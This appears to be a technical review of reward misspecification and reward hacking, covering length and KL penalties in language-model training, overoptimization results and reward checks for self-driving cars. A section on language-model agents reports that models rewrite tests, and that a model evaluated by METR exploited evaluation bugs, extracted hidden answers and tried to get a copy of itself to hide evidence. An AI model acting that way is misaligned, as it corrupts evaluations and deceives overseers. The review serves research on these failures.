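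The improvement didn't last in every run. In a 4-billion-parameter model, average length fell at first and then rose again, mostly because wrong answers got longer. He and colleagues suspect that continued pressure damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. They propose splitting each group of responses into its shorter and longer halves and comparing their accuracy. The reward then favours shorter or longer responses according to which half was more accurate, and neither if they tie. They report up to 4 percentage points more accuracy than plain GRPO on a 2026 mathematics contest, and up to 37 per cent fewer tokens than the original model.

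*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead weakens the penalty on correct answers to problems with a low success rate. Both approaches address the fact that problems need very different amounts of reasoning. In the data for *The Halt Vector*, correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. When the researchers analysed existing responses, a separate limit for each problem looked much better than a single limit. In training, however, the simple penalty beat every version with separate limits.

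The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how well the model used them. Penalising a visible sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign without changing the behaviour. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that suggests search queries, notes that a short response may mean that the request was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query. Under constant pressure to keep responses short, that model eventually stopped reasoning and its suggestions got worse.

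### A price on drift

The drift penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, the objective for a prompt $x$ is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

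Here $y$ is a response, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the model's own responses, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. A response that has become four times as likely as it was at the start of training contributes log 4, or about 1.39. Software usually spreads this penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

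An action cost is lowest when a robot does nothing, whereas the KL penalty is lowest when a language model responds exactly as it did before training. The engineer's choice of starting model therefore determines which behaviour incurs no penalty.

Unlike most problems in this field, this one has an exact solution, which *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

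where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, put the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

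The best policy therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10 per cent under the starting model, and all other responses have a reward of 0.

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Best probability of the rewarded response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
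| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

A larger weight on the drift penalty keeps the model closer to where it started and reduces the effect of the reward. The change is gradual, unlike the sudden stop of the one-torque robot. As with an action cost, only the ratio of the reward to the penalty weight matters. A response that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

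Undeserved reward has the same effect in the formula. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the error multiplies that response's probability by about 22,000 before normalisation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about faulty checkers. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it can't direct the policy towards correct responses because it contains no information about which ones are correct.

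The Kimi Team measures drift from the model's previous version instead of the original. This limits drift within each round of training but not total drift. If every round reached its best policy under the same reward, ten rounds with a penalty coefficient of 1 would produce the same model as one round with a coefficient of 0.1.

### Overoptimising a learned reward

Engineers added the KL penalty to RLHF mainly because reward models are unreliable on text unlike their training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They trained language models on the proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

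The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The score is back at its starting level when $d$ is about 2.7 times as large, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more training before the gold score fell. More comparison data helped too, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely did better than chance.

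In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted, whether or not training included the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. The rise and fall of the gold score has more support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in those methods didn't prevent the decline.

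Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty can protect against errors in the proxy reward, which they model as the true value of a response plus an error. Their answer depends on how rare very large errors are. As errors get larger, their probability falls at least exponentially if the distribution is light-tailed, such as a bell curve, and more slowly if it is heavy-tailed.

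Suppose a model learns to produce responses with a reward above some high threshold $t$, and does so with probability $10/t$. This adds at least about 10 to its average reward. The KL divergence from the starting model depends on how often that model already produced such responses.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability | KL if the old probability was $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL if it was $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
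|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the model can gain the same reward with less and less drift by producing rarer and more extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach any reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model. The penalty works when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. In that case, as the penalty coefficient falls towards zero, the true value of the best policy rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

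The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences that one of them would score too highly found only a small gain in reward, on text that the starting model would almost never write. But the researchers doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured supports this doubt, because the gold score should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent. The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with a high reward exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them, and a reward with an upper bound rules them out.

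### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

Whether training includes a KL penalty now depends partly on where the reward comes from. RLHF typically keeps the penalty, as does the original form of GRPO, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Several published training runs that reward correct answers have dropped it. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, but its step-by-step results don't test the effect of dropping the penalty separately. *UloRL* (2025) takes the same approach for very long outputs, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites another 2025 run, by Hu and colleagues, that improved reasoning without a KL penalty.

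Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers. The reward is then bounded, so the heavy-tailed failure can't occur, and there is no reward model to become unreliable as the text changes. But programs can make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a noisy checker and finds that, without a penalty, the model ends up using only good solutions or only bad ones, depending on how reliable the checker is. With a penalty, it settles on a mixture that depends on the penalty's coefficient. The penalty limits the damage from a bad checker but also keeps some bad solutions when the checker is good.

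A KL penalty doesn't make up for a badly chosen length penalty. The model in *Selective Latent Thinking* lost a third of its accuracy on GSM8K even though it was trained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04.

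## How the written reward and the wanted behaviour come apart

The length penalty that reduced a language model's accuracy on GSM8K by a third had too high a weight. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting. They also describe ontological misspecification, where the reward uses the wrong measure of the right concept, and rewards whose scope is too narrow.

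| Kind | Traffic example | Locomotion example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Penalising acceleration too little when the designer wants short journeys and low emissions | An action-cost weight of 0.01 when wear on the gears justifies 0.1 |
| Wrong measure | Rewarding average speed in order to shorten journeys | Penalising squared action to save energy when the actions are target angles |
| Too narrow a scope | Monitoring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Penalising power in a humanoid's legs but not in its arms |

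Wrong weights and wrong measures overlap. Leaving a term out gives it a weight of zero, so the omission could also be called a wrong weight, but Pan and colleagues class a reward that ignores political cost as a wrong measure. The distinction is still useful because a sweep over weights can fix only a wrong weight. For example, if a robot's actions are target angles, squared action doesn't measure energy, whatever its weight.

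### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues designed nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments. For each proxy, they also wrote a true reward, which they used to score the trained policies but not to train them.

In the traffic environment, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where a highway narrows from four lanes to one. In the COVID environment, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies.

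| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Kind | True reward fell as models grew | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
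| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Measure | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxy rewards, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those cases, true reward fell abruptly when the network passed a certain size and the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this switch a phase transition.

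They also varied capability in three other ways, each in a single environment. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward. In traffic, they rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps, and finer steps lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID environment, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

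The clearest example is a highway on-ramp, where the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge the autonomous car into the highway traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which meant the highway cars never had to slow down. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but average commuting time got much worse because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

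An example with invented numbers shows why stopping can give a higher proxy reward than merging. Suppose 20 cars drive on the highway at 30 metres per second, and one more car merging would slow all 21 to 27. The average speed is then 27 if the car merges and (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6, if it stops. Because the proxy reward is the average speed, the stopped car counts as one slow car among 21, however long it waits.

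In the COVID environment, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier. It kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low, but it restricted people before they could see any sign of an outbreak. The true reward penalised this as politically damaging, but the proxy reward had no such penalty.

### Getting a weight wrong

Four of the nine proxies gave a term too little weight, and only the one for lane changes did more harm as networks grew. The other three weights may still have been inadequate. In Riverraid, a larger network did no harm, but longer training with the same kind of fault first raised and then lowered the true reward, which was for staying alive while moving smoothly. A true reward that doesn't fall with network size may also be poor at every size. One of the researchers, labelling policies for a later test, marked 7 of the 10 from the merging task with a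 wrong weight as problematic, although the labels were relative to other policies.

The study tried one wrong weight for each of these terms, so it can't show how harm grows with the size of the error. For an action cost, a short calculation gives a limit. Suppose the true objective is speed minus $w$ times effort, or $S - wE$, and the designer writes a smaller weight $w'$. Let policy A be the best under the true weight and policy B the best under the written one. Since B scores at least as well as A under $w'$,

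$$(S_A - wE_A) - (S_B - wE_B) \le (w - w')(E_B - E_A).$$

The true reward lost by using the wrong weight is at most the error in the weight times the extra effort. In HalfCheetah, the squared torques sum to at most 6, so setting the weight to 0.05 when it should be 0.1 loses at most 0.3 per step. A cheetah running at 5 metres per second earns at least 4.4 per step after the penalty.

Behaviour can change much more than the true reward does. Near the critical weight in the one-torque model, a tiny error in the weight can stop the robot completely, yet the true reward barely falls because walking earned hardly more than standing still.

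This limit assumes that training finds the best policy and that the true objective is a weighted sum of the two quantities. It is also of little use when the penalised quantity can become very large. No such limit applies when the reward uses the wrong measure, since the stopped car can wait on the ramp indefinitely.

### Proxies that are never hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can improve a policy by the proxy reward without any risk of making it worse by the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

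$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Leaving out the kitchen can then give two policies the same score when their true rewards differ, but it can't reverse their ranking.

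This guarantee fails if a robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day, and another cleans the whole house on a random 40 per cent of days and otherwise does nothing. The attic cleaner earns 1 a day under both rewards. The occasional cleaner averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in true reward but 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from the proxy, so the attic cleaner scores higher on the proxy even though it earns less true reward.

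The same trick works against almost any proxy. If we randomly mix a policy that scores highest on both the true reward and the proxy with one that scores lowest on both, we can adjust the mixture to match any other policy's true return or its proxy return. If the two matches need different mixtures, a mixture between them beats that policy on one reward and loses on the other. A proxy is therefore unhackable only if both matches need the same mixture for every policy, in which case it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

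Skalse and colleagues prove that, for the set of all stochastic policies in problems with finitely many states and actions, an unhackable proxy either ranks policies the same way as the true reward or rates them all equally, which makes it useless. The result also holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. But if the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as with the robot that, for each room, either always cleans it or never does.

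Under this strict definition, a single misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, however small the difference. Writing 0.09 for a true action-cost weight of 0.1 would normally be enough, although in HalfCheetah the error could lose at most 0.06 per step. Misrankings also count when they involve excellent policies that score poorly on the proxy, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a reward that is simpler than the true objective and still safe under any amount of optimisation.

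### Why true reward can rise and then fall

An imperfect reward often works well for a while. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with geometry. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

A policy takes each action in each state with some long-run frequency, and its return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid, and training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the written reward fastest. If the directions for the written and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. But when the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new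 direction may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose a robot's speed sensor also registers the shaking of its body. The proxy reward is speed plus half the shaking, and the true reward is speed minus half the shaking. Speed can't exceed 1 and shaking can't exceed 3.

| Stage of training | Speed | Shaking | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot reaches its top speed | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
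| End | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

At first, the robot mostly speeds up, and both rewards improve. After it reaches its top speed, only more shaking can raise the proxy reward.

This suggests when to stop training. In the example, the proxy rises by about 1.12 for each unit of distance the policy moves until the robot reaches top speed, and by 0.5 after that. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, training is safe as long as this rate stays above $\sin\theta$ times the rate when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. Here the angle is 53 degrees, so the threshold is 0.8 × 1.12, or about 0.89, and training stops when the robot reaches top speed. If the designer had known that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.38 and training could have continued, because no true reward that close to the proxy would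 penalise shaking.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to a few hundred states. They chose true rewards at random and blended them with other random rewards to make proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random and the problems small, this figure is weak evidence of how often an engineer's reward for a walking robot will fail.

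Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might start to fall. The rule also depends on the designer's estimate of the angle between the written and true rewards, and it may give no protection if the real angle is larger. The researchers recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential.

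Better optimisation can also find a policy that nobody had considered, and a flawed reward may look sound until then. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which HalfCheetah learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

### Proxies that work only on familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The definition requires the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

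This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, because a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it beats the starting point. It also explains why a high correlation between the proxy and true rewards does little to prevent hacking. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data from normal driving contain almost no examples of the proxy's error there. Pan and colleagues likewise found reward hacking in several cases where the two rewards were strongly positively correlated.

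Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. If $r$ is the correlation under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, and a policy spends half its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time. The divergence is then at least 24, and the proxy must improve by about 3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement.

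The formula suggests reducing the proxy reward by a penalty based on this divergence. The KL penalty in language-model training is similar, but it compares the probabilities of actions rather than the situations that result from them. In the glucose environment, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

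The table gives true rewards, where higher is better. The penalised policies used the chi-squared penalty at the best strength Laidlaw and colleagues tried.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
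| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In traffic and glucose control, the penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic environment it achieved only 11 per cent, perhaps because good policies there look very different from the base policy. Choosing the best penalty strength also requires a way to measure true reward, which a designer may not have. For the language model, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. They didn't train on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

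The two studies use different true rewards for glucose control. Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient with little money, for whom the true objective is the total cost of treatment, so a policy that reduces health risk by using more insulin scores badly. Laidlaw and colleagues take health as the true objective and cost as the flawed proxy. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking therefore depends on whose objective the designer was supposed to serve.

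### Adding a penalty for each bad behaviour

People usually respond to reward hacking by penalising the behaviour they have just noticed, and this can work. If the cleaning robot's proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, adding a reward for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, provided the robot either always or never cleans each room. Pan and colleagues mention a hide-and-seek game in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The boundary is exact, so a penalty for crossing it covers every version of that behaviour.

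A patch to the reward is more likely to fail when it targets a symptom. If the designer in the traffic example subtracts 5 from the reward whenever a car is stationary, the policy can avoid the penalty by letting the car creep along the ramp at 0.5 metres per second.

| Behaviour | Average speed | Reward with the patch | Time to cover 500 metres of ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19 seconds |
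| Stop | 28.6 | 23.6 | Never |
| Creep | 28.6 | 28.6 | 1,000 seconds |

The patch works against stopping but leaves the original incentive in place, because average speed still improves when the car keeps out of the way. Rewarding short commutes removes that incentive, so the designer doesn't have to foresee that the car might creep instead of stopping.

A patch to the reward can also create a new way to score well. In one Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks typically steered more skilfully, so they survived longer and scored more points, but some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it neither crashed nor shot. The shooting penalty wasn't a response to earlier misbehaviour, but it shows the risk of penalising an activity when the agent can do nothing instead. Fixing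 the simulator is a better remedy here than adding another penalty.

New penalties can also interfere with old ones. For example, Kim and colleagues' gait penalty made their robot slip slightly more. Designers who replace penalties with constraints still have to foresee bad behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

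Designers might instead penalise whatever an automatic detector flags. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests. They also warn that a policy trained against a detector has an incentive to find behaviour the detector misses.

Some theory supports repairing rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as a reference policy. The corrected reward is therefore not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This guarantee covers the whole corrected reward, and a designer doesn't get it by adding a penalty for the misbehaviour seen in the latest video of a robot.

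Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tries to reduce reward hacking without listing bad behaviours. The method gives a reward less weight where several estimates of future return disagree, or where annotators disagree about the reward. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents than with standard methods in small grid worlds, and also tested the method on two simulated walking robots. The annotators were simulated too, so the result is weak evidence about human feedback. The method assumes that rewards are least accurate where they are most uncertain. This can fail, as in the on-ramp example, where average speed is the wrong thing to reward even if the simulator measures it perfectly and every estimate of it agrees.

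### Cheating by language-model agents

Language-model agents can write and run code, so they have more ways to raise a score than a walking robot does. In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort these into four levels. At the first, a model exaggerates surface features such as length. At the second, it takes a shortcut and invents reasoning to go with it. At the third, it exploits the biases of whatever judges its answers. At the fourth, it changes the environment that produces the score, for example by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. They consider one-off patches insufficient against this range of behaviour, but they base this on other people's results, not an experiment of their own.

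In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, struggled to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model cheated on software tasks. The test included more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR summarises the results as a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that a model completes half the time.

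METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

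| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and the attempts are the same. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Scoring those attempts as failures may underrate a model that could have solved a task honestly.

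These results come from testing, so we can't tell from them which training rewards, if any, taught the model to cheat. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in its own documentation.

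METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because this reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

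## Testing and revising a reward function

The designer of the on-ramp reward could have found its fault without training an agent, by calculating the average speed when the car merges and when it stops. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) presents eight checks, most of which need no training, and applies them to the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely and had to ask the researchers behind nine of them for missing details.

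### Eight checks

| Fault | How to look for it | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Find terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers included shaping |
| Wrong order | Score two behaviours that everyone would rank the same way | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong attitude to risk | Calculate how many successes offset one failure | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
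| Loopholes | Compare the return from a bad behaviour with the return from a corrected version | No blatant cases |
| Missing outcomes | List everything that matters and look for a term that measures it | All 10 rewards lacked at least one outcome |
| Double counting | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Ask whether the designer changed the reward to suit one learner | All 8 groups that described their process had done this |
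| Incomplete description | Look for the reward, discount factor, termination rules and step length | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

Double counting, trial-and-error design and an incomplete description are only signs of a possible fault. Failing any other check means the reward has a fault. Some results depend on judgement, particularly the count of missing outcomes, because nobody has agreed on a full list of what a good drive involves.

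Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) subtracted half the squared steering angle at every step, a shaping term that closely resembles an action cost. Knox and colleagues count it as shaping because steering straight is often a way to drive well but isn't the purpose of a journey. If the designer wants a comfortable ride, sideways acceleration would be a more direct measure. The steering term probably did little harm, since an angle of 0.2 radians subtracts only 0.02 from a reward of about 5. The reward function in another paper penalises lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

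Penalising an outcome can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, as when a fuel penalty discourages accelerating out of danger. But if the weights are right, avoiding the collision is worth far more than the fuel, so accelerating still increases the total reward. A shaping term has no value of its own to justify such a trade-off. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

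### How many successes offset one crash

Chen and colleagues' reward function subtracts 10 for a crash. At 5 metres per second, the car earns 4.9 every tenth of a second, so it makes up for the crash penalty by driving about one metre. A car that crashes halfway along a 125-metre route earns about 600, and a parked car earns −50. Completing the route earns 1,225, so the learner still gains by avoiding a crash, but a policy that crashed on every trip would score higher than one that left the car parked.

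Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked. Suppose it completes $n$ trips for every crash, and let $G_{\text{success}}$, $G_{\text{idle}}$ and $G_{\text{crash}}$ be the returns from a successful trip, a parked car and a crash. Driving and staying parked earn the same when

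$$n\,G_{\text{success}} + G_{\text{crash}} = (n+1)\,G_{\text{idle}}, \quad\text{or}\quad n = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}}.$$

One of these rewards, from Isele and colleagues (2018), is for crossing a junction and gives 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre turn that takes 4 seconds.

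| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The car completes the turn | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| The car waits until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| The car crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

The formula gives $n$ = 9.1/1.8, or about 5, so five successful turns offset one crash. The car could crash as often as every 110 metres before staying parked became the better choice. The number of turns needed depends on the time limit. For junctions with a blocked view, the limit was 60 seconds, so waiting earned −3. If the turn still took 4 seconds, fewer than two successes would offset a crash, because the penalty for waiting makes the risk more attractive.

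Under the strictest of the nine rewards, which came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, a policy that crashed every 1.02 kilometres was still acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, which implies that such a driver crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. They took drunk driving to be 37 times as risky as sober driving, so a sober driver of the same age would crash about once every 75,000 kilometres. They print the return from LeTS-Drive's crash as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, and their 1.02-kilometre result uses the second figure.

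The crash penalty in Isele and colleagues' reward would have to be about 180,000, instead of 10, to set a safety standard equal to the drunk teenager's record. It would have to be almost 7 million to match the sober teenager's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a turn across traffic is riskier than an average 20 metres of road. But even if drivers made only one such turn per kilometre and had all their crashes there, the penalty would have to be about 3,600 to match the drunk teenager's record. The human crash rates also include only crashes reported to the police.

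A penalty this large might teach the car never to move, like the robots that learned to stand still. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well or raising the penalty gradually during training. Either way, the final weight should match the risk that people accept, which doesn't depend on how well the current policy drives.

The same kind of calculation can reveal faults in a progress reward. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If the reward is proportional to progress, both earn the same on average, but most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

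Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the weights come from prices. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs 11.60 dollars. A walking robot that uses 150 joules per metre needs about 0.04 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, which costs roughly one cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A designer who wants a large energy penalty therefore needs a reason other than the cost of electricity, such as battery range or wear.

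### The risks of trial and error

Designers usually revise a reward by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the weights until they like the result. Knox and colleagues warn that this can overfit the reward to the algorithm and training time the designer used. For instance, a designer might choose a reward after short training runs and then train the final agent for much longer, although a different reward would have worked better over the longer run. If researchers later use the reward to compare algorithms, the algorithm used to tune it has an unfair advantage.

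Two reasons can justify changing a reward after watching an agent: the designer is adjusting a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, or the agent's behaviour has shown the designer something new about what they want. For example, if a robot scuffs the floor and the designer realises that the floor matters, adding a term for it corrects the objective, whereas lowering a collision penalty because the agent wouldn't move doesn't correct the objective.

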